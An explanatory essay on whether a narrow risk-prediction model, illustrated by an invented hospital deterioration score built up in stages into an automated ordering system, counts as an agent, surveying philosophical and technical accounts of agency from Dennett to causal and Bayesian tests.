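# Whether a narrow predictive model can be an agent when it is embedded with other components

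## Risk scores and the systems built around them

A risk score is a formula or computer program that takes in facts about a case and returns the estimated probability of one kind of event. Banks use risk scores to estimate whether a borrower will default, hospitals use them to estimate whether a patient will get worse, and some American courts use scores such as COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Risk scores are predictive models, which are functions, usually learned from data, that map inputs to an estimate of something unknown. They are narrow, meaning each is built for a single task.

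An agent, broadly speaking, is a system that selects its behaviour in pursuit of goals. By most accounts of agency, a risk score is not an agent. But engineers usually connect the score to alarms, other models and software that can place an order or refuse a loan, and the resulting system can look much more like an agent than the formula inside it does. A specific case makes it easier to judge whether the system really is an agent, and whether the formula then has any share in its agency.

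### The ward score

The case is an invented one. A hospital has a "ward score" that estimates the chance that a patient on a general ward will deteriorate within 24 hours. It uses heart rate (beats per minute), breathing rate (breaths per minute) and the level of lactate in the blood (millimoles per litre), which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen. The formula is:

log-odds = −5 + 0.02 × heart rate + 0.06 × breathing rate + 0.2 × lactate

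The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Working in log-odds lets the formula add up its terms freely, since log-odds can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. To get back to a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For a patient with a heart rate of 100, a breathing rate of 20 and a lactate of 2, the sum is −5 + 2 + 1.2 + 0.4 = −1.4, which gives a risk of about 0.20. For a patient with readings of 80, 16 and 1, the sum is −2.24 and the risk is about 0.10. The coefficients are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody should use them on a real patient.

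In a real score of this type, the coefficients come from past cases. Statisticians collect old records and note, for each patient, the readings and whether the patient deteriorated. They then search for the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose a trial set of coefficients gives one past patient a risk of 0.20. If that patient did deteriorate, the trial set earns a factor of 0.20; if not, it earns 0.80. The product of these factors over all patients is the likelihood:

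L = ∏ pᵢ^yᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the risk that the formula gives patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 if not. In this procedure, called logistic regression, a computer adjusts the coefficients until L is as large as possible. Developers commonly fit the model on one set of patients and test it on another, as *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* describes, because a formula can match the patients it was fitted on and still do badly on new ones.

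This fitting produces a record of associations. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, which explains the method to infectious-disease doctors, warns against reading the resulting odds ratios as causes. In the ward score, for example, a sedative that slowed the first patient's breathing from 20 to 12 would lower the score from 0.20 to 0.13, but it might well harm the patient.

Some risk scores come from a panel's judgement rather than from data. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that experts drew on clinical experience to design NEWS2, the standard warning score for adult patients across NHS England.

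### Training and use

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) separate a "building" phase from a "use" phase, and the difference matters for questions about agency. The ward score's coefficients change in response to data during building, which is something like learning, but they stay fixed during use. The thousandth patient with readings of 100, 20 and 2 gets the same 0.20 as the first, whatever happened to the 998 in between. If the hospital refits the score every January, people decide to do so and choose the records.

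eCARTv5 is a real score close to the invented one. It estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Churpek, Carey and colleagues fitted it to 901,491 admissions from 2006 to 2022 (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 2025). It combines 97 inputs using gradient-boosted trees rather than a weighted sum. These are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The team then ran the finished model on 205,946 new admissions in 2023 and 2024. Given one reading that preceded a deterioration and one that did not, it ranked the first higher about 83% of the time.

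Even a score that ranks patients well can improve outcomes only if it prompts clinicians at the bedside to act and the event was preventable, as Churpek and colleagues note. *Multicenter impact of a real time early warning system on mortality* describes a health system that had already tried two other warning scores, which brought complaints of alarm fatigue and no measurable benefit. The health system then introduced eCART at seven hospitals, together with set workflows for nurses and rapid response teams (the staff who come when a ward patient is in trouble) and regular feedback on how each unit was doing. Among patients with high scores, deaths fell from 12.1% to 10.3%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. The new score and workflows were also introduced together, so their separate effects cannot be determined from these figures.

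### Six stages

The invented hospital now adds to its ward score in stages. Stage 0 is the score alone. It takes three readings and outputs 0.20, and nothing further happens unless somebody looks at the number and decides to act on it.

At Stage 1 the hospital adds one line of code that sounds an alarm at a fixed threshold of 0.15, so the patient at 0.20 sets it off and the patient at 0.10 does not. People chose the threshold, which involves a trade-off between catching more deteriorations and raising fewer false alarms. When Churpek and colleagues tested eCARTv5 on a large set of past admissions, a threshold of 93 out of 100 caught 51.8% of the readings that preceded a deterioration, but only 9.0% of the flags were correct. Raising the threshold to 97 made 14.2% of flags correct but caught only 38.6% of those readings.

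Hospitals already run arrangements much like Stage 1. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes one at 11 hospitals. Software recalculates a risk score, the Epic Deterioration Index, every 15 minutes and alerts the rapid response team when a patient enters the highest risk category. The team then assesses the patient and decides what to do. After the hospitals adopted this arrangement, the share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the study, credited "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

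Stage 2 adds more task models, none of which receives anything from another. The clinician's screen now shows their outputs next to the ward score, such as the estimated chance of a bacterial infection or of kidney injury, and only the clinician combines them. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) suggests what a real version might look like. The team trained models to predict which of ten treatments, from antibiotics to a ventilator, a deteriorating patient needed, and proposed pairing these models with a warning score to advise clinicians. Physicians had to review the patients' charts by hand to determine which treatments they should have got, because hospital records show only the treatments they did get. The models' accuracy varied a lot from one treatment to another.

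Stage 3 is the big step in engineering terms. The hospital joins the task models to four new components:

- an outcome model, which represents what would follow from each available action, such as giving fluids, starting antibiotics, calling the rapid response team or waiting;
- an objective, by which the system ranks those options, for instance as few deaths and intensive care transfers as possible, with some allowance for the harms of treatment;
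- a controller, which selects an action;
- an actuator, which places the order in the hospital's ordering system.

Ordinary program code, or scaffold, calls each model in turn and passes the results along. The system needs the outcome model because the ward score has no term for treatment. The score estimates how patients with certain readings tend to fare, so it cannot compare fluids with antibiotics. These parts form a composite system, in which the outputs of some components are inputs to others. The system has a policy, a rule that maps its observations to actions. It also runs in a closed loop, since fluids change a patient's heart rate and the new heart rate goes back into the ward score. In the European Commission's vocabulary, the system has moved from predictions and recommendations to decisions, because a recommendation becomes a decision once a machine applies it automatically.

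The Stage 3 policy stays fixed even if its orders turn out badly. Stage 4 adds learning from the results of the system's own orders. If patients who received fluids at certain readings keep doing worse than the outcome model estimated, the system revises its estimates and starts to order something else. The Commission's guidelines call this capacity "adaptiveness", meaning that the system's behaviour changes during use, so the same inputs may later produce different results. The ward score itself can stay unchanged as the policy changes, still returning 0.20 for readings of 100, 20 and 2.

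A Stage 4 system gets better at pursuing an objective that the hospital wrote. A Stage 5 system can also revise that objective or replace its own components. For example, it could give more weight to freeing beds and less to avoiding transfers, or swap the ward score for another model.

### Three questions about agency

People who ask whether such a system is an agent may mean different things. Some are asking whether it is an agent at all, meaning that it selects its behaviour in pursuit of goals in any sense, and this can be a very low bar. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, treat agency as several capacities that come in degrees. At the bottom they place things that merely start one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus, such as a motion-sensitive light switch, and they add that nobody thinks these have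 much agency. Other accounts set stricter tests, and many disputed cases depend on which test is used.

A second question is whether the system is an intentional agent. The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines this as an entity that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. For List, beliefs represent what things are like, and desires represent a state to bring about or rank such states. To meet this definition, a system must have something that functions as a belief and something else that functions as a desire, and these states must explain what the system does. The definition itself does not require consciousness.

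Moral agency, which means that the system can itself be held responsible for what it does, requires still more. A cat stalking a bird plausibly acts on something like a belief about where the bird is and a desire to catch it, yet nobody holds the cat responsible as they would a person. List gives the example of a sleepwalker. Judges treat accidental harm by someone asleep quite differently from a planned crime by someone fully in control of their faculties, even though both are human. So a hospital system might pass the first test and fail the second, or pass both and still leave all of the responsibility with the people who built and run it. People arguing about AI make a mistake when they deny that a system is an agent because it cannot be blamed, or blame it because it pursues a goal.

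### The model and the system around it

Each of the three questions can be asked about the ward score or about the Stage 3 system. One could be an agent when the other is not, though people don't usually distinguish them in everyday talk about "the AI".

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a model as trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects the parts. They wrote these definitions for neural networks, but the same division applies to the ward score, where the formula and its four numbers are the model, and the feed from the patient's record, the screen and the alarm are other parts of the system. They also attribute the capacity to act to the system. A game-playing model may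 produce a probability for each move, but other parts of the program make the move.

An AI system can fall far short of being an agent. Under the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, so adding a user interface to a model could be enough. Chai and Railton write that "All agents are systems, but not all systems are agents." The European Commission acknowledges that the Act does not define "AI agent", so the Act cannot be used to determine which systems are agents.

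Where to draw the boundary of a system is also partly a choice. Sun and colleagues discuss a program that produces a credit score. On a strict reading of the OECD's influential 2019 definition, the program is not an AI system because it has no actuator; bank staff approve or refuse the loan. But the OECD's diagram allows a human to serve as the actuator, and then the program and the loan officer form one hybrid system. Stage 2 could just as easily be called an agent by counting the clinician as a part. That would be true enough, but we would learn nothing about the machinery from it. For the ward score and its additions, it is more useful to include only the machine components in the system and leave the clinicians outside.

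List argues that if a computer runs a system that has free will, the free will belongs to the system as a whole and not to the computer as a physical device, just as a person, not a brain, makes a choice. Distinguishing a system from its hardware is not quite the same as distinguishing it from one of its models, but the same caution applies to agency here. When the Stage 3 system orders antibiotics, it does not follow that the ward score ordered them, nor is the system merely a four-term sum because the ward score is one.

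The hospital example makes it easy to distinguish the model from the larger system, because the ward score can stay the same from Stage 0 to Stage 4. If agency appears at a later stage, a change in the model can't explain it. Either the agency belongs to the larger system, or a model can become an agent through its surroundings alone, as a stone becomes a doorstop when someone puts it against a door.

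## What makes a system an agent

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets colder than a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. Philosophers and computer scientists often test definitions of agency on it because it is very simple but acts on the world and has something like a goal. They disagree mainly about what counts as evidence of agency. Some look at how well an observer can predict a system by treating it as rational, and some look at its capacities. Others consider how it would respond if its actions began to have different effects, or whether a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed reaction does.

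### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what an object will do. An observer who takes the physical stance reasons from the object's material make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the object will work as its designers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

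The third strategy is the intentional stance, in which the observer treats the object as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The observer then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Chess players predict chess programs this way, without needing to know anything about their code. They expect a program to leave a knight alone if taking it would lead to the loss of a rook.

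Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires when the intentional stance makes its behaviour "reliably and voluminously predictable". He holds that any such system is a believer in the full sense, with no further question about whether it "really" believes anything. Strictly speaking, this is a test for what List calls an intentional agent, but later writers have adapted it to goals alone, so it can also be used to test for agency in the broader sense.

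For Dennett, an object is not an intentional system if attributing beliefs and desires to it does not help an observer predict its behaviour. His hard case is a lectern imagined to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. A rational being with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If a correct prediction were enough, everything would be an intentional system. Dennett excludes the lectern because everybody already knew that it would not move, and the observer chose the belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and many computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to make a prediction.

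One objection to that answer is that what is practical depends on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat from its wiring. Robert Nozick, another philosopher, suggested imagining Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement particle by particle. They would need the intentional stance for people no more than the engineer needs it for the thermostat. So it might seem that humans have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who can't predict them from physics alone.

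Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict the exact motions of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. A different broker could have placed the same order with different movements and different words, and the market would have reacted the same way. Martians who don't see that all these movements are ways of placing the same order have overlooked a pattern that exists whether or not anyone cares to see it. In another example, a woman on the telephone learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. To reach the same prediction, a Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way.

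Dennett concludes that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. He does allow, however, that two different sets of beliefs and desires may predict a person's behavior equally well, and that there is then no further fact about which set is right.

Dennett admits that his own presentation sometimes encouraged a more relativist reading. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an earlier passage in which he wrote that the question could be settled pragmatically, without asking whether the object really has beliefs. Some later mathematical versions of his idea also tend toward this reading. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats a description in terms of goals and beliefs as a perspective an observer can choose to take, not an inherent property of the system.

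*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a stricter version of the test. Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A simple trigger explains this behavior, because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes have only one thing in common, which is that in each the animal could do something that would bring it food. Saying that the animal wants food and thinks its action will get it then gives a single explanation for events that a chemist would have to explain one by one.

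Under Bennett's unity condition, people may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because "cold, so switch on" already covers every case. This seems a better reason for excluding the thermostat than the cleverness of engineers, since it concerns the thermostat's own behaviour. Bennett grants that unity comes in degrees, but points out that some things can still have none.

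### Profiles of capacities

Even an improved version of Dennett's test sorts systems into only two groups, and a bacterium, a chess program and a person could all end up in the same one. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, therefore keeps Dennett's idea as a minimum and adds further ways in which systems can differ. Dung's account has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
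|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks out certain states in many situations and maintains them against disturbance | Calculates the expected value of each action from what it would lead to and how good that would be |
| Autonomy | Starts to act without a person prompting it | Relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | Controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises | Acts on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
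| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching for what they lead to | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them | No separate level |

The high level of goal-directedness contrasts with habit. A system that runs on habit has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, but it doesn't represent the results that make them worth doing. Suppose a hospital system has learned by habit to transfer patients with certain readings to intensive care, and the hospital then finds that transfers cost much more than it had thought. The system will keep transferring these patients until new experience weakens the habit. A system that stores the value of a transfer separately from its likely effects can change its choice as soon as the value changes. Psychologists test for the same difference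 in animals with outcome devaluation experiments, in which they make a reward less attractive and see whether the animal still works for it.

Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for everything else in the account. A robot that picks its movements at random is not an agent, because its activity serves no purpose, even though it starts itself and may well affect its surroundings. A pocket calculator is not an agent either, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. Saying that it "aims" at correct sums therefore does not help anyone predict what it will do. Dung sides with the later Dennett on whether goals depend on the observer, holding that they are objective patterns in behaviour.

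A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lacks efficacy as Dung defines it, and Dung accepts that such a person has diminished agency. This result is uncomfortable because many people would say that the person has lost power over the world but is as much an agent as before. The account does at least locate the loss in efficacy, since the person still scores high on the other four dimensions. Dung also avoids ranking everything on a single scale, so one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some.

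Chai and Railton list seven capacities that roughly form a cycle. The system represents its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours available to it (representation). It has goals, or some way of valuing results (goal-directedness), and uses them to assign an expected value to each behaviour (expectation). It then selects one and starts it (decision-making), and it can link such choices over time and track their progress (planning and self-monitoring). When the result differs from what it expected, it revises its expectations (learning). It can do all this more or less without outside control (autonomy).

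On one account, an agent's capacities form a "functional kind", meaning that they support one another and together allow a system to pursue a goal as circumstances change. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from an AI company, goes further, arguing that a system can have a model, memory, tools and goals and still not be an agent if nothing organises them so that the system acts when it should.

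Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva or a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, so long as everyone keeps its limits in mind. The larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and start itself up from time to time to check for dust. A grain of sand might drift along the same path as the larva, but nothing inside the grain uses information about its surroundings to direct its movement.

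Which dimensions to use is an open question. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook surveys several disciplines and arrives at eight: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (reflecting on one's own goals and reasons), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. Unlike Dung's list, this one includes embodiment and omits efficacy. Crook then rates a video recommender trained to maximise watch time. It scores high on goal-directedness and structural coherence and very low on reflexivity and embodiment. Its autonomy is low to moderate because it acts only when a user turns up.

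Crook calls the choice of dimensions "far from perfect" and the numerical ratings rough estimates. A profile like this can describe the recommender well, but deciding whether it is an agent also requires a cut-off. Dung offers minimal goal-directedness as one, while Chai and Railton prefer not to look for a canonical definition.

### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock can block a pipe as well as any plug, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

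Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with a chance of 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with a chance of 0.9 and on the left with a chance of 0.1. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

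choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So the mouse should go right. If somebody changes the chance that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It should also go left if the chance stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

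Kenton and colleagues draw a causal diagram with three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable also has a "mechanism variable", which fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, or policy.

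The added variables separate two kinds of experiment. If an experimenter picks up the mouse on a single trial and puts it down on the right, this changes the mouse's position but no mechanism, so the mouse has no chance to adapt. If the experimenter moves the cheese on every trial, a mechanism has changed, and the mouse can learn about it from repeated attempts. To look for an agent, the experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes in response. If it does, the diagram gets an arrow from that mechanism to the decision rule. The arrow means that the rule for choosing depends on the consequences of the choice, which is roughly what it means to act for the sake of a result.

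To separate ends from means, the experimenter next makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The experimenter also checks that the adjustments stop when the mouse's choices have no effect on anything. If the decision rule still changed, something other than the pursuit of results would be driving it.

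Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. They assume, among other things, that agents always choose the best available policy and that the experimenter can set each mechanism at will. Real animals and hospitals do not meet these two assumptions, so the procedure is easiest to apply in software simulations and thought experiments. The definition does not require that anyone be able to run the experiment.

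Under this test, a thermostat by itself is not an agent because it does not adapt. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room even colder. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the altered heater, they would have wired the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count this larger system as an agent.

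They say the same about most policies that come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The policy is usually frozen after training, so it doesn't adapt if its actions later start to have different effects, and it is therefore generally not an agent. Training and policy together do qualify, because a training run in the changed world would have produced a different policy. By the same reasoning, the hospital's Stage 3 system, which has a fixed policy, would fail the test by itself, while the Stage 4 system could pass.

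Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is more convincing for the trained policy than for the thermostat. In reinforcement learning, the part that adapts is software that engineers could leave running. With the thermostat, the part that adapts is its human designers, so the claim that the thermostat and its creation process form an agent comes close to the uncontroversial claim that engineers are agents.

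The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the diagram, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples is a common learning design in which a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose an action. In a detailed diagram, the method finds two agents with different goals. The critic aims for accurate estimates, and the actor aims for whatever the critic rates highly. In a coarser diagram of the same program, which omits some of the variables, the method finds a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard both diagrams as accurate.

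*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) concludes that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. It argues that this holds even for the properties that Barandiaran and colleagues had proposed as essential to agency. Attributions of agency can still be wrong, because once we fix the variables, there is a fact about whether the mouse changes its rule when the cheese moves.

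### Goals and fixed reactions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take another route from Dennett's idea to a formal test, and theirs needs only a record of what the system has done. They compare two ways to describe the record. One treats the system as a device, with a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs. The other treats it as an agent, with a goal that it pursues more or less competently. If an observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

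P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and D is their probability if it is a device, averaged over all the reaction rules. The averaging favours simple explanations. There are a great many possible reaction rules, so if only one elaborate rule fits the behaviour, it adds very little to the average and D is small. If a single simple goal would lead to the same behaviour, A may be much larger.

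The test took place in a small simulated world, where a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions let each move depend on the triangle's last move and on what was in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and more than a hundred trillion possible fixed rules.

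The scores are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better explanation. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the device description scored 18.16 and the agent description 11.31, which means the behaviour was about 940 times as probable under the agent description. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was much better, scoring 18.01 against 37.48. An agent doesn't have to be efficient, because a triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as one.

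The hard case in these experiments is a triangle that follows the walls. An onlooker might say that it wants to avoid them, but it scored 20.09 as a device and 45.55 as an agent, where lower is better. Orseau and colleagues take this to show that the apparent purpose disappears once a simple rule, "turn right at a wall", explains the behaviour. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals they had allowed, so the comparison was not a fair test of the agent description. The result depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they treat the result as a subjective probability that reflects what the observer already knows and assumes.

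Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the test. First, if a mouse makes only one choice, between left and right, "it goes right" is already as short as a description can be. "It wants the cheese" cannot improve on it, so the mouse would not qualify as an agent. Second, the test considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake something that produces the ideal behaviour by accident for an agent. Their example is the rock in the pipe, which may not be the best one, since "it stays where it is" is at least as simple as "it wants to block the water". The objection applies better to a complicated machine that happens to do what some goal would require, but would keep doing the same thing if the circumstances changed.

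The test of Orseau and colleagues has the advantage that an observer can apply it to a recording. The causal test requires somebody to intervene in the system's world, or at least to know what would happen if they did. On a hospital ward, for example, nobody can reverse the effects of treatments to see how the software responds.

The two approaches differ most clearly on trained programs that no longer learn. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, includes a network that proposes moves and plays well even without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that this network only reacts to the position on the board. They consider it a strong candidate for the intentional stance, because a mechanical description of it would mostly be a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. Kenton and colleagues generally do not count frozen policies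 as agents, and this network fits that verdict because it would keep playing for more territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a third approach, which is to ask whether a system's internal workings are consistent with an interpretation in which it holds beliefs, updates them properly and acts rationally towards a goal. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of someone who has to act without seeing everything that matters.) A system could pass this test even if a mechanical description predicted it equally well, so the result does not depend on how clever the observer is.

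### Functional agency

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adapt the causal definition into a checklist for engineers. They work at IBM Research and are mainly interested in systems built from language models and other tools. A system has what they call functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- action generation: it can use information from its environment to produce actions that serve some objective;
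- an outcome model: it can represent how actions relate to outcomes;
- adaptation: when that relationship changes, it can change its behaviour so that it does at least as well by the objective as before.

Kenton and colleagues' causal test has no separate condition about what is inside the system. Miehling and colleagues add one because they think a system needs some model of what its actions do to direct them at an outcome. The difference could matter for systems that learn by habit, in Dung's sense. A program that adjusts how highly it rates each action will eventually respond when its actions stop working, so it passes the causal test as long as it keeps learning. It is much less clear whether the program has a model of what its actions do.

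Each condition comes in grades. An outcome model may contain only associations (the lowest grade), represent the effects of interventions (the middle grade), or represent what would have happened if the system had acted differently (the highest grade). An advanced robotic gripper reaches the middle grade on outcomes because it models how force moves an object. It can also update its policy when one of its parts becomes less responsive. Large language models get the lowest grade on outcomes, on the grounds that they hold correlations between prompts and responses. Even that seems generous, because such correlations don't obviously represent what an action would bring about.

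### Verdicts on the thermostat

All of these accounts connect agency with behaviour that serves a goal, and under none of them is a system an agent merely because it has effects. None requires an agent to be conscious or to choose its own goals, and Miehling and colleagues explicitly limit functional agency to the choice of means. The accounts also agree on most of the clear cases, such as people and rocks, but they disagree about the thermostat. The table applies Dung's definition and Chai and Railton's definition to it.

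| Account | Is a thermostat an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Barely | Beliefs and desires do predict it, but there are very few of them |
| Bennett | No | One kind of input always triggers one kind of output |
| Dung | Probably, at the minimal level | It restores a temperature after disturbances |
| Chai and Railton | With a very low profile at most | It has a sensor and a set point but cannot plan or learn |
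| Kenton and colleagues | Not by itself | It would not adapt if the heater began to cool |
| Orseau and colleagues | On the borderline | "If cold, heat" is about as simple as "keep the room near this temperature" |
| Miehling and colleagues | No | It has no outcome model and does not adapt |

People disagree about what counts as an agent partly because they use the word for different purposes. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves it for systems that deliberate with a model of the world, as humans do, and calls a thermostat "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense. This definition suits a paper about human decision-making and free will. Somebody who wants to explain how goal-seeking could begin in very simple organisms has good reason to use a definition that includes simpler systems.

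Dennett's discussion of the thermostat suggests that the dispute fades as the device gets richer. He calls the thermostat the most degenerate case of an intentional system that could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment. It may have half a dozen "beliefs", such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but nothing about it is specific to heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment.

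Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being reorganised internally, and it becomes more natural to say that its states are about heat and about this room. He sees no point at which belief suddenly begins. If the device changed dealers after one stopped delivering, it would also count as an agent on the stricter accounts, because it would be adapting to a change in what its actions bring about and would need some record of what each dealer does.

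The hospital's Stage 1 alarm has a fixed threshold, like a plain thermostat, but it doesn't control the result. A thermostat runs the boiler, which warms the air around the thermostat's sensor. The alarm only makes a sound, and whether the patient's readings improve depends on whether a nurse comes and what the nurse decides to do.

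## Why a risk score alone is not an agent

At Stage 0, the hospital has only the formula, without even an alarm. The case against calling it an agent has four premises:

1. An agent selects among options in the light of their effects.
2. The ward score has no options, and it represents no effects of its output.
3. While the score is in use, no state of the world counts as success for it.
4. The score's rule stays fixed when the consequences of its output change.

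Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the score is not an agent. Premises 3 and 4 are for people who instead define agency by goals or by adaptation.

### Options and effects

Premise 1 has to cover more than foresight. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes a learning method called Monte Carlo control. A program plays a game many times, records the total reward that followed each move in each situation, and then favours the moves with the highest averages. The program never represents where a move leads, but the averages depend on it, so the effects of moves still shape its choices. Butlin counts such programs as agents, which seems right, since many animal habits probably form in a similar way.

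So a system can meet premise 1 either by representing the effects of its options or by having learned from those effects. The ward score does neither. For readings of 100, 20 and 2 it returns 0.20, without comparing that number with any other it might have returned. None of its inputs concerns what happens afterwards, so the result is the same whether a nurse responds to it or nobody reads it. Its coefficients came from records of how patients with certain readings fared before the score was in use, so those records contain nothing about the effects of its output.

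Some classifiers, such as AlexNet, seem to select an answer. This image-recognition network from 2012 assigns a probability to each of 1,000 labels, and the most probable label serves as its answer. It ranks the labels by how well they fit the picture, regardless of what would follow from attaching them.

The Stage 1 alarm's code compares the patient's risk with 0.15. It does not compare the effects of sounding the alarm with the effects of staying silent, although these two outputs look more like a pair of options. The people who set the threshold made that comparison, and the code applies their answer to every patient.

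### Success and adaptation

According to Dung, a system with a goal keeps seeking some state and restores it after disturbances. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places systems without a goal at level zero of a scale of goal complexity and counts nothing at that level as an agent.

It is hard to find a goal for the ward score. The patient's recovery can't be one, because the score returns the same number for the same readings whether patients recover or die. The score doesn't maintain its displayed value either. If a faulty screen shows 0.02 instead of 0.20, nothing in the formula detects or corrects the error. The hospital can check whether about 20 in every 100 patients with a score of 0.20 deteriorate, but people carry out that check, and the result doesn't change what the formula returns next. It is just as hard to find a goal for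 the alarm, because no part of it registers whether anybody came.

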